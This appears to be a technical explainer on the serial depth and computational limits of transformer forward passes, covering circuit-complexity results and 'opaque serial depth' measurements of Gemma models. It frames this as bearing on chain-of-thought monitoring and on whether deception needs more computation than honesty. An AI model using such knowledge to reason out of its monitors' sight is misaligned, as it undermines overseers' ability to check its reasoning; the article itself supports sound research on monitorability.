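# How much a neural network can compute in one forward pass, and whether training favours fast algorithms

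## What limits the computation in one forward pass?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights or parameters, until the outputs fit the training data. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Because the layers and weights are fixed, an engineer can count the operations in a forward pass before seeing the input. An ordinary computer program can repeat a loop ten times for an easy input and a million times for a hard one, but a standard network can't adjust its number of operations in this way. Its architecture therefore sets a limit on what it can compute in one pass that no choice of weights can exceed.

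Whether training favours fast algorithms is a separate question from how much a network can compute in one forward pass. Many algorithms may fit the training data and also fit inside the network, and some finish sooner than others. Some AI safety researchers have hoped that training favours the faster ones, because deceiving people may take more computation than being honest with them. We need to know the hard limit on computation before we can understand what such a preference could mean.

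### Why information only moves upward

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) writes out a transformer's forward pass as a short algorithm. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand) and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

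The first part is attention, which moves information between positions. At every position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying that position's vector by three weight matrices. It compares the query with the keys at the same position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. The second part, the feed-forward network, handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so a result from an early layer can reach the last layer unchanged. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks a token. That token is added to the end of the text, and a new forward pass begins.

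Each transformer layer after the first gets its input from the layer before it, at the same position and earlier ones, so later layers cannot send results back to earlier layers within a pass. Suppose that a model reading a detective story has worked out who the murderer is by layer 40, and that the next inference needs an operation for which only layer 5 has the weights. Layer 5 has already run in this pass. The model keeps the keys and values from earlier positions for the next token's pass, but the first layer that can use layer 40's output is layer 41. The result can reach layer 5 only through the token that the model writes, which enters the next pass at layer 1. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on the fact that only the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before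 it answers, carries information from later layers to earlier ones in a transformer.

Designers can build networks that break the rule. *Turbo Connection* (2026) adds a link from the highest layer to the lowest, which increases the longest path through the network from L, the number of layers, to kL for an input of k tokens. Some models that repeat their layers may also break the rule, if later tokens can use keys and values stored at greater depths (MBaert, 2026, *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*). The discussion below is about ordinary transformers.

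### Total work and serial depth

One problem starts with five cups in a row, A B C D E, and a list of instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction is one of the 120 permutations of five cups, and the task is to find the single permutation that has the same effect as the whole list. The order of the instructions matters. Swapping the first two cups and then moving the last cup to the front gives E B A C D, but reversing the two moves gives A E B C D. Mathematicians call this task the word problem of the group of permutations, and "multiplying" two permutations means finding the combined effect of doing one and then the other.

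The obvious way to multiply eight permutations is to multiply the first two, multiply the result by the third, and so on. This chain takes seven steps, and each step must wait for the one before it. But the result is the same however the permutations are grouped, as long as they stay in order. We can therefore multiply the four adjacent pairs at the same time, then multiply the four results in two pairs, then multiply the last two results. This tree still contains seven multiplications (four, two and one), but it takes only three rounds. With 1,024 permutations, the chain takes 1,023 steps and the tree takes ten rounds.

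The two methods do the same total work, which is the number of operations, but differ in serial depth. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. It limits how short the running time can be, however many processors are available. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures, which come from the study of parallel computing.

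Some tasks are harder to split into parts that can be computed in parallel. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares a pile of easy Sudoku puzzles, whose blanks can be filled in independently, with one hard puzzle in which each blank depends on the others. The total computation may be equal, but extra processors speed up only the easy pile. Another of the paper's examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that changes step by step under eight simple rules. As far as complexity theorists can tell, no general method can predict the row many steps ahead much faster than computing the rows in between. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a claim about the general case, and particular instances may have shortcuts.

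### Counting the operations

For total work there is a handy estimate, about two operations per parameter for each token: one to multiply by the weight and one to add the product to a running sum. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, add a term for attention and arrive at

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width,

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors, and the width is the length of the vector at each position. In their standard design N is about 12 × layers × width².

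By this formula, a model with 50 layers and a width of 4,096 has just over 10 billion parameters, and the first term comes to 20 billion operations per token. With 1,000 tokens of context, the attention term adds 0.4 billion, or 2%. The two terms are equal at about 49,000 tokens, twelve times the width. Other counts differ. For example, How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts the crossover at eight times the width, which would be about 33,000 tokens here. The difference is mostly in which operations the formulas count. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) explains that some formulas count comparisons with later tokens, which the model discards, and that Kaplan and colleagues' formula does not.

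Only a model's active parameters, those it uses for a given token, contribute to the computation in a forward pass. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds several feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral-8×7B uses two of its eight experts for each token, so each token passes through only a quarter of the feed-forward parameters (*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2025).

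Twenty billion operations sounds like room for a lot of thinking. Nearly all of them happen side by side, though. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the serial depth of a standard transformer, in operations that each take two numbers and return one, at roughly

layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ input length + 17).

The logarithms come from the same tree as before. To add up 4,096 products a processor needs 12 rounds of pairwise addition, and to add up 8,192 it needs 13. So doubling the width or the input adds a few rounds to each layer and adds no layers at all. For the 10-billion-parameter example, the formulas give:

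| Model | Parameters | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, width 4,096, input of 8,192 tokens | 10 billion | 3,900 |
| Same, with twice the input | 10 billion | 3,950 |
| Same, with twice the width | 40 billion | 4,100 |
| Same, with twice the layers | 20 billion | 7,800 |

Quadrupling a network's parameters by widening it increases its depth by 5%. By contrast, an older kind of network, the fully recurrent network, takes in tokens one after another, and its depth grows in proportion to the length of the input, as *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) points out.

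Liu and colleagues criticize machine-learning papers for reporting computation as a single figure, which treats width and depth as interchangeable. Kaplan and colleagues provide some support for treating them this way. They found that a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. But the loss is averaged over a lot of web text, most of which presumably doesn't require long chains of dependent steps, so a model could fail badly on the few passages that do with little effect on the average.

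### Circuits, and the price of speed

Theorists study the limit by asking how fast the resources for a task must grow as its input gets longer. They model computation as a circuit, which is a network of gates without loops where each gate computes a simple function of its inputs. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Each circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so handling every length n requires a family of circuits. The family has polynomial size if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, rather than doubling with every extra bit of input.

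Three relevant classes of problems can be solved by circuits of polynomial size. AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A majority gate resembles an artificial neuron that adds up its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. In NC1, gates have at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length n. TC0 contains everything in AC0, and NC1 contains everything in TC0.

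Constant depth is the natural match for a transformer because the number of layers does not grow with the prompt. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) surveys proofs that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision are inside TC0 if they write no intermediate steps. This is consistent with the logarithm of the input length in the depth formula above, because the depth of a sum over all positions depends on the gates allowed. The sum takes one step if a gate can have any number of inputs, but if a gate can have only two, it takes a tree of additions whose depth grows with that logarithm.

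The tree for multiplying permutations belongs in NC1 because a small circuit of fixed size can multiply two of the 120 permutations, and the number of rounds grows as log₂ n. No one knows whether a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size could do the same job, but Li and colleagues report a widespread conjecture that none can.

Without the restriction on size, limiting depth would hardly constrain what a circuit can compute. Any function on inputs of a given length can be written as a lookup table, with one row for each possible input and its answer. A circuit can implement the table with one AND gate per row to recognise the input and OR gates to collect the answer, so it is only a few gates deep. For eight permutations of five cups, the table has 120⁸ rows (about 4.3 × 10¹⁶), or about four million for every parameter in the example model, and a ninth permutation would multiply the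 number of rows by 120.

Smaller lookup tables also save little depth for the width they add. A table of every product of four permutations would cut the tree for eight permutations from three rounds to two, but it would need 207 million rows, compared with 14,400 for a table of pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude lookup tables from their definition of depth by allowing only circuits of polynomial size. Sheffield and colleagues set a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates, which a table for thirteen permutations would exceed. They say the limit can be this high because complexity theorists doubt that there is any good general way to reduce depth by adding a modest amount of width, though nobody has proved that no such method exists.

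### What the limit leaves open

A network with eight layers, each able to carry out one round of multiplications, can multiply eight permutations using either the chain, which takes seven layers, or the tree, which takes three. Both take the same number of operations to run. The count in Kaplan and colleagues' formula depends only on the number of layers, the width, the number of parameters and the context length, not on what the weights compute. If the tree has the product ready at layer 3, the remaining five layers still run, and passing the answer upward takes as many operations as computing it would have. Unless the designers add a way to stop early, the hard limit therefore gives no reason to expect one algorithm over the other.

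If training still tended to produce the tree, the cause would be something other than the hard limit. A learning process's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well. A soft preference for speed would be one such bias, a tendency to produce faster algorithms among those that fit the data and lie within the hard limit. But training might also produce the tree because it is easier to find or simpler to encode in weights, regardless of its speed.

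If the same network is given sixteen permutations, the chain needs fifteen layers and no longer fits, while the tree needs only four. Finding the tree in this network would not show whether training prefers fast algorithms, because the network could not have used the chain. Evidence for a preference has to come from cases where both algorithms fit.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports a small result on transformers of various depths trained on the same synthetic data. A known algorithm gives the right predictions for this data in a definite number of steps. Below a certain number of layers, the transformers' predictions got worse, as expected from the hard limit. Transformers with more layers than they needed tended to spread the same computation over all of them rather than finish it early.

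## Which problems are beyond a fixed-depth transformer?

If a task needs longer chains of dependent steps as its input grows, a transformer with a fixed number of layers should run out of layers at some input length. Theorists make this precise by expressing the forward pass as a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size, then looking for problems that no such circuit can solve.

### Rebuilding a transformer as a circuit

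Later work builds on the version of the first stage in Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). Their transformer has a fixed number of layers, and on an input of n tokens, the vector at each position fits into c log₂ n bits for some constant c. With c = 2 and 1,024 tokens, for example, each vector fits into 20 bits.

Vectors this short keep lookup tables polynomial in size. A function of c log₂ n bits has 2^(c log₂ n) = n^c possible inputs, and its table has one row for each. The AND and OR gates described earlier, with a layer of NOT gates before them, implement the table at depth 3. Each table covers only one or two positions of the prompt at a time.

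The circuit then copies the forward pass:

1. It turns each token and its position number into a vector. A table does this at depth 3.
2. For every pair of positions, it computes an attention score from the two vectors. The table now has 2c log₂ n input bits, which is still few enough, and the circuit handles all n² pairs side by side at depth 3.
3. At each position, it adds up the n scores to get the total by which it must divide them. A table would need n^(cn) rows for this, because the scores together contain cn log₂ n bits. Majority gates solve the problem, since circuits that have them can add n numbers at a constant depth. Call that depth s.
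4. It divides each score by the total and multiplies the result by the other position's vector, using tables of depth 3.
5. It adds up the n weighted vectors, again at depth s.
6. It combines the sums with the position's old vector and applies the feed-forward network, using a table of depth 3.

Everything after the first step makes up one transformer layer, with a depth of 3 + s + 3 + s + 3 = 9 + 2s. A transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. This depth doesn't depend on the input length n, and the circuit has polynomial size, so every problem the transformer can solve is in TC0.

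The number of layers must be fixed because the circuit's depth would otherwise grow with n. The limit on precision keeps the tables small and prevents one position from copying the entire prompt into its own vector, where a very powerful feed-forward network could do the task. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any program relied on infinite precision. Still, log₂ n bits are enough for a position to store the number of any other position, which attention needs to locate information.

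Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that a program with very little memory can compute the functions inside each layer. This makes the circuits uniform, meaning that one small program can write out the circuit for every input length. Without uniformity, the circuit for each length could have unrelated answers built into it, and such families can "solve" even problems that no algorithm can. The proof covers only a single forward pass, so it no longer applies once the model's output is fed back in as input.

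The proof uses little of the transformer's structure. The score in step 2 could be any function of two short vectors, and the feed-forward network could be any function of a few such vectors. The proof relies on each layer processing all positions at once and combining them only by adding. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallelism also makes large-scale training practical, so they call this a tradeoff. They mention that the restriction might help learning by ruling out some hypotheses, but they have no evidence for that.

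### Does precision matter?

Real models use numbers of a constant size, usually 16 or 32 bits, however long the prompt is. Li and colleagues show that with constant precision, and rounding after every addition, a fixed-depth transformer is in AC0, the smaller class without majority gates, because rounded sums get stuck. Suppose a machine keeps only two significant digits and counts by adding 1. It gets to 100, but 101 rounds back to 100 and the count stops. Li and colleagues treat the running total as the state of a finite-state machine. Adding the same number to two totals never reverses their order, and they prove that a machine with this property can't count in cycles, which puts it in AC0.

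So such a transformer can't compute whether a long enough string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, a problem called parity. This result needs no unproved assumption, because mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits can't compute parity.

Inputs may have to be very long before constant precision limits a transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, consider a transformer that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, giving each a weight of 1/n. At constant precision, 1/n eventually rounds to zero. This takes about 10⁴² tokens with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, about 10⁸ with the standard 16-bit format, and only about 2,048 with an 8-bit one. These figures account only for the size of single weights, and a running total could stop changing earlier. They conclude that letting precision grow with log n models real transformers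 better than holding it constant.

Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proves that transformers stay in TC0 even if the number of bits of precision grows as any polynomial in n. Lookup tables would be too large here, since a number with n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. Chiang instead builds on earlier proofs that TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of this length, and he computes the exponentials in attention from the first terms of an infinite series. He also proves that a transformer that gives a positive output for "yes" and a negative one for "no" stays in TC0 even with exact arithmetic, as long as the output's distance from zero is at least 2^(−p(n)) for some polynomial p.

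Both Chiang and *The Parallelism Tradeoff* assume that the machine computes a sum precisely and rounds only at the end. If it rounds after every addition instead, the order of the numbers affects the result. For that case, Li and colleagues prove the TC0 bound for fixed-point numbers of logarithmic length, but the question is open for floating-point numbers of that length. Transformers that use floating-point numbers of constant length are in AC0 anyway, so the open question matters more to the theory than to real machines.

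### Problems that are probably outside TC0

The standard example is the word problem for five cups, in which the network has to multiply a long list of permutations. Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is complete for NC1, which means that AC0 circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of permutations whose product gives the answer. If a TC0 circuit could multiply the list, adding the translation in front of it would solve every problem in NC1 at constant depth, and TC0 would equal NC1. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the word problem for lists of every length. The same is true of A5, the group of 60 permutations that take an even number of swaps, which researchers often use in experiments.

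The number of cups makes a big difference. Both word problems are regular languages, which are tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can do by reading the input once from left to right. Chiang cites a theorem that every regular language is either complete for NC1 or in a class inside TC0 called ACC0. The four-cup problem is in ACC0, and transformers with suitable position encodings and an idealised form of attention can handle every regular language in that class. Another of Chiang's examples shows how similar easy and hard tasks can be. A transformer can check whether the brackets in a formula like (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) match, but working out whether the formula is true is complete for NC1.

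Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. It is complete for L, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only as log n. Since L contains NC1, a fixed-depth transformer that solved connectivity would put both L and NC1 inside TC0, so the same conjecture rules out both tasks. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study whether taking many samples helps when the model must pick which of two points connects to the start. They show that if TC0 does not contain L, a majority vote over polynomially many short answers does no better than chance on long inputs, because a constant-depth circuit can also count the votes.

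Harder problems need weaker conjectures:

| Task | Beyond fixed-depth transformers if |
|---|---|
| Multiply permutations of five cups; evaluate a true-or-false formula | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Decide whether two points of a graph are connected | TC0 does not contain L |
| Find the output of a given circuit | TC0 ≠ P |
| Decide whether any assignment of values makes a formula true | TC0 ≠ NP |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Each class here contains the ones above it. Someone might one day find a constant-depth circuit for permutations, but that would not cast doubt on the last row.

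Nobody has proved any of the four conditions. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) describes the separation of TC0 from NC1 as a major open problem. In monotone threshold circuits, which have no NOT gates and no negative weights, removing one level of depth can provably force the size to grow exponentially. But transformers have negative weights, and some functions that are hard for monotone circuits are much easier for general ones.

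### Limits that need no conjecture

Researchers have definitely ruled out a few tasks besides parity. One is computing the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s, which counts, for example, the ways to assign n jobs to n workers, one each, when each worker can do only some of the jobs. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* excludes it only under an assumption. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* proves a slightly tighter bound on what transformers can compute, and complexity theorists already knew that the permanent lies outside that bound.

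*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) takes a different approach. Suppose that a prompt contains several railway timetables, each giving the next station for every combination of current station and line. The timetables come in reverse order, with the one for the last leg first, and the prompt ends with the starting station and the line to take on each leg. In an ordinary language model, positions can use only earlier text, so the positions that hold the timetables have no information about which lines the traveller will take. Combining timetables in advance would require preparing for a huge number of possible journeys. The final position has access to all the instructions, but it has to look up each leg to find where the next one starts.

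Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer with L layers can't complete L legs unless its width grows as a power of n. With L + 1 layers, a width that grows as a power of log n is enough. The proof treats each layer as a round of messages between parts of the prompt and shows that, after L rounds, the information needed for the answer still hasn't reached the end of the prompt. This argument requires that no position can attend to later text. If every position could attend to the whole prompt, a number of layers proportional to log L would be enough, and proving a similar lower bound for such transformers would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

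This theorem applies only when the width times the bits per number is at most n^(1/2^(4L)). For it to apply to a two-layer transformer with a width of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, the prompt would need at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. An earlier result on a single layer, in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), also holds only when the functions to be combined have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. These theorems prove that limits exist in principle, but they don't predict failures on realistic prompts.

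### Too much work for one pass

The circuit results are about depth, but total work is also a limit. A forward pass can't finish a task that needs more operations than the pass performs, even if the task splits perfectly into parallel parts.

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) estimate that a language model uses roughly N²·d operations to process a prompt of N tokens, where d is the model's width. They measured 109,243,372,873 operations when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct processed a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or set a small algebra problem. This count fits the estimate of two operations per parameter for each token, and the N²·d term dominates only for long prompts. They then cite the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. It shows that for any reasonable time limit, there are problems that no program can solve within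 the limit but that a computer can solve with somewhat more time. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate".

This conclusion doesn't follow. The hierarchy theorem guarantees that some tasks need more than N²·d operations, but it doesn't show that any particular task does, and the paper's examples mostly don't. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. The matrices contain 2n² numbers, so the prompt length N is at least 2n² tokens and N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d. For 100 × 100 matrices, the task takes a million multiplications, and N²·d is at least 400 million times the width d.

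Another of their examples is to compute how many sentences of k tokens a vocabulary of n tokens allows. The answer is n^k, which can be computed without listing the sentences. Listing them does take exponential time, but only because the list is exponentially long, and the model runs a new forward pass for every token it outputs.

Sikka and Sikka also argue that models can't check each other's work, because checking is often harder than solving. Their example is a claimed shortest route through 20 cities, for which they count about 10¹⁷ alternatives. But the Held–Karp algorithm finds the exact shortest route through n cities in about n²·2ⁿ steps, or 420 million for 20 cities, far fewer than the Llama model used on 17 tokens. Checking can also take much less computation than solving. To check a claimed product AB = C of two n×n matrices, we can apply both sides to a few random vectors, which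 takes on the order of n² operations and catches nearly all errors.

The argument works for some tasks, such as predicting what an arbitrary program will output after N⁵ steps. No method can do this for every program in far fewer steps than running it, so a single pass limited to N²·d operations must fail on some long inputs.

If a transformer can write intermediate steps, each token it writes adds another forward pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer with an idealised form of attention and logarithmic precision can solve only problems that take time n² or less if the number of steps it writes is proportional to n. Limiting the number of steps therefore still limits the total work, but that limit rises as the model writes more. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that with a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the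 problems in the class P. With no limit on steps, a transformer can simulate any computer.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that models can escape the limit by reasoning at length before answering. They argue that a single step may need more work than one pass can do, and that real token budgets are too small for many tasks. The first objection is weak, because any program can be broken into steps small enough for one pass, which is how the proofs about written steps work. The second is correct for many tasks, but developers set the token budget and can raise it.

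Tools weaken the argument further. A model can write a short program that runs for N⁵ steps on an ordinary computer, and writing it takes no longer when N is larger. Sikka and Sikka apply their theorem to agents, but it covers only agents that do all their computing inside the language model. They list composite systems as one way around the limit.

### Real inputs are finite

The circuit results are asymptotic. If a task is outside TC0, every fixed-depth transformer fails on some sufficiently long input, but the proofs don't estimate how long. They also don't show how often it fails, since one wrong answer counts as failure. The polynomials that bound circuit size can also be enormous. In a real model, a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, so a lookup table covering every possible value would need 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ rows. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their bound doesn't rule out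 practical transformers solving hard problems on short inputs.

In a follow-up, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that transformers can solve many of the tasks outside TC0 with a number of layers that grows only with log n. For regular languages, including the word problem for five cups, they use the pairwise tree described earlier. It takes four layers for each doubling of the input length, for a total of 4 log₂ n + 5, with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number.

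For connectivity, the network repeatedly doubles the maximum length of the paths it has found. It starts with direct connections between points. In the next round, it finds that i connects to j in at most two steps if i connects directly to some point k and k connects directly to j. The round after that joins two of these paths to cover up to four steps, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 points. Each round takes two layers, and the total is 2 log₂ n + 18 layers, rounded in the same way.

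These formulas also tell us how large an input a given number of layers can certainly handle, if the weights are right:

| Layers | Permutations in the list | Points in the graph | Padding tokens for the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 128 | 2.1 million |
| 50 | 2,048 | 65,536 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 80 | 262,144 | 2.1 billion | 10²⁸ |

The introduction to Merrill and Sabharwal's paper gives limits of 107 permutations for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, but these figures leave out the rounding. They call the limits for 80 layers practically unbounded, which seems fair for permutations but not for graphs. Their method for graphs needs one padding token, an extra input position with fixed content, for every combination of points i, k and j, so even 128 points require about two million. It also needs some attention heads that can attend to later text, which ordinary language models lack.

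Increasing a transformer's width is much less effective than adding layers for handling longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length n. If the usual conjectures are true, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial to make up for the missing layers.

That suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them, so Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on 100 million sequences from A5, with lengths up to 1,024. The network had to give the running product at every position. For each design, they recorded the longest prefix on which the best of several training runs was at least 95% accurate. With a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the results fit

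layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

By this formula, 6 layers can handle about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310. At a fixed depth of 6 layers, increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 raised the fitted length only from about 9 permutations to about 30. Only four widths were tested, all at that depth, so the exact relationship between width and length is uncertain, but adding layers helped far more than adding width.

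The trained networks needed 4.8 layers per doubling, slightly more than the theoretical construction's 4. But they did far better overall, since the construction guarantees only 16 permutations with 24 layers. The formulas give a sufficient number of layers, and trained networks can evidently manage with fewer. If the fitted line continued to 80 layers, a network could handle a million permutations, but the experiment included at most 24 layers and 1,024 permutations. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the networks learned the tree.

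For permutations and other regular languages, the asymptotic limit may matter little in practice for a deep model. It matters more for other tasks, such as finding the output of a given circuit. This problem is complete for P, so no transformer of logarithmic depth can solve it for all inputs unless every problem in P has a circuit whose depth grows only as a power of log n. A transformer that works through the chain of gates directly will run out of layers when the chain is only a little longer than the network is deep.

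## How many serial steps does a real model have?

The proofs in the last section are about inputs that keep getting longer, so they don't give the number of serial steps in any particular model. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between points that a person can read. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens, so opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

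The measure is meant to help with monitoring. Developers look for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, or by having another model read it. This works best if the model has to write down its reasoning to do anything hard. Whether it has to depends on how much it can compute between tokens.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth for the function that a network computes, whatever code implements it, so they don't have to settle what a layer is. Counting layers would be simpler, but normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, might or might not count as one, and attention involves a longer chain of operations than a single matrix multiplication.

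### From a network to a number

For a network with S parameters that computes a function f, the definition is

depth(f) = the smallest possible length of the longest input-to-output path, among all circuits that compute f and whose size is polynomial in S.

The wires in these circuits carry numbers, and there are two types of gate. One type combines two numbers using an operation where grouping doesn't matter, such as adding, multiplying or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number. The function may have several pieces, but each piece must be analytic, which roughly means that a power series can represent it. The exponential and the function that sets negative numbers to zero both qualify. Every gate adds 1 to the depth.

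The condition on size excludes the lookup tables described earlier. With two-input gates, a table for n bits of input has a depth of about n, whatever the function. A table would not reduce the measured depth of current transformers, because a prompt of 32,768 tokens at 18 bits each has about 590,000 bits, while the models below have depths in the thousands. But a future network might run for millions of steps between readable points, and without the condition a table could make it look much shallower than it is.

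Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model that runs many times as one large circuit, in which the output of each forward pass feeds into later ones. For each readable point in the circuit, they calculate the depth of the computation that produces it from the readable points feeding into it. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Splitting the network's long sums into pairwise additions turns the network itself into such a circuit. The algorithm works backwards from a readable output until it reaches another readable point. At each operation, it adds the operation's own depth to the largest depth among that operation's inputs.

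The paper's example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

1. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, for a depth of 2.
2. Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights at the same time (1), adds the products in pairs (2), and sets negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 4.
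3. The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network does 24 multiplications, but only three of them are on the longest path.

### The figures for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose code is public. In these bounds, T is the number of tokens in the context, and the logarithms are rounded up.

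| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | At maximum context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, attention covers only the last 512 tokens in 22 of the 26 layers, and the whole context in the other four. The longest path through a 512-token layer has 169 steps: 71 in attention, 28 in the feed-forward network, 68 in four normalisations, and 2 for adding results to the existing vector. With a context of T tokens, a whole-context layer has 151 + 2 log₂ T steps, because attention sums over all T positions twice, once to turn its comparisons into proportions and once to add up the values.

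The 22 short-range layers therefore contribute 3,718 steps, and the four long-range layers contribute 604 + 8 log₂ T. Another 48 steps convert tokens to vectors at the start and vectors to predictions at the end. The total is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps, or 4,490 at the maximum context of T = 32,768 tokens.

Depth depends mostly on the number of layers, as in Sheffield and colleagues' formula. All four models have between 173 and 188 steps per layer.

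Of the 169 steps in a short-range layer, 82 only rescale vectors (the four normalisations, plus another inside attention), and most of the others are rounds of adding up long lists of numbers. A depth of 4,490 therefore doesn't mean that the model can follow an argument with 4,490 steps. If each step of an argument took one whole layer, the model would have room for 26.

The count also depends on the gates. Sheffield and colleagues get an upper bound of 1,954 for the same model at the same context length. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a single gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights and add the results. Two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers also fit into one value, and much of the rescaling can run alongside other operations. A short-range layer then takes 73 steps instead of 169. Both bounds are correct under their own counting rules, so depths are comparable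 only when the rules are the same. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's.

### Automatic counts and mixture-of-experts models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that applies the algorithm to models written with the JAX programming library. It takes a few seconds, while checking a calculation by hand takes several hours, and it needs only the architecture, so developers can run it before training. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones because it misses shortcuts. For example, it may count adding a constant to a sum of six products as an extra step, even though adding seven numbers in pairs takes three rounds, the same as adding six.

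The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. This makes some sense, since experts run in parallel and adding more of them doesn't add serial steps. But the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and a context of 128,000. With 28 layers, Gemma's depth would be about 6,600, so the difference in layers accounts for about two-thirds of the gap.

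Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, got the opposite result with the same program. It gave a depth of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter dense version. They explain that the program counts the operations that sort tokens by expert, so that the hardware can process them in batches, and then restore the original order. The model's function doesn't require these operations, so the extra depth isn't real.

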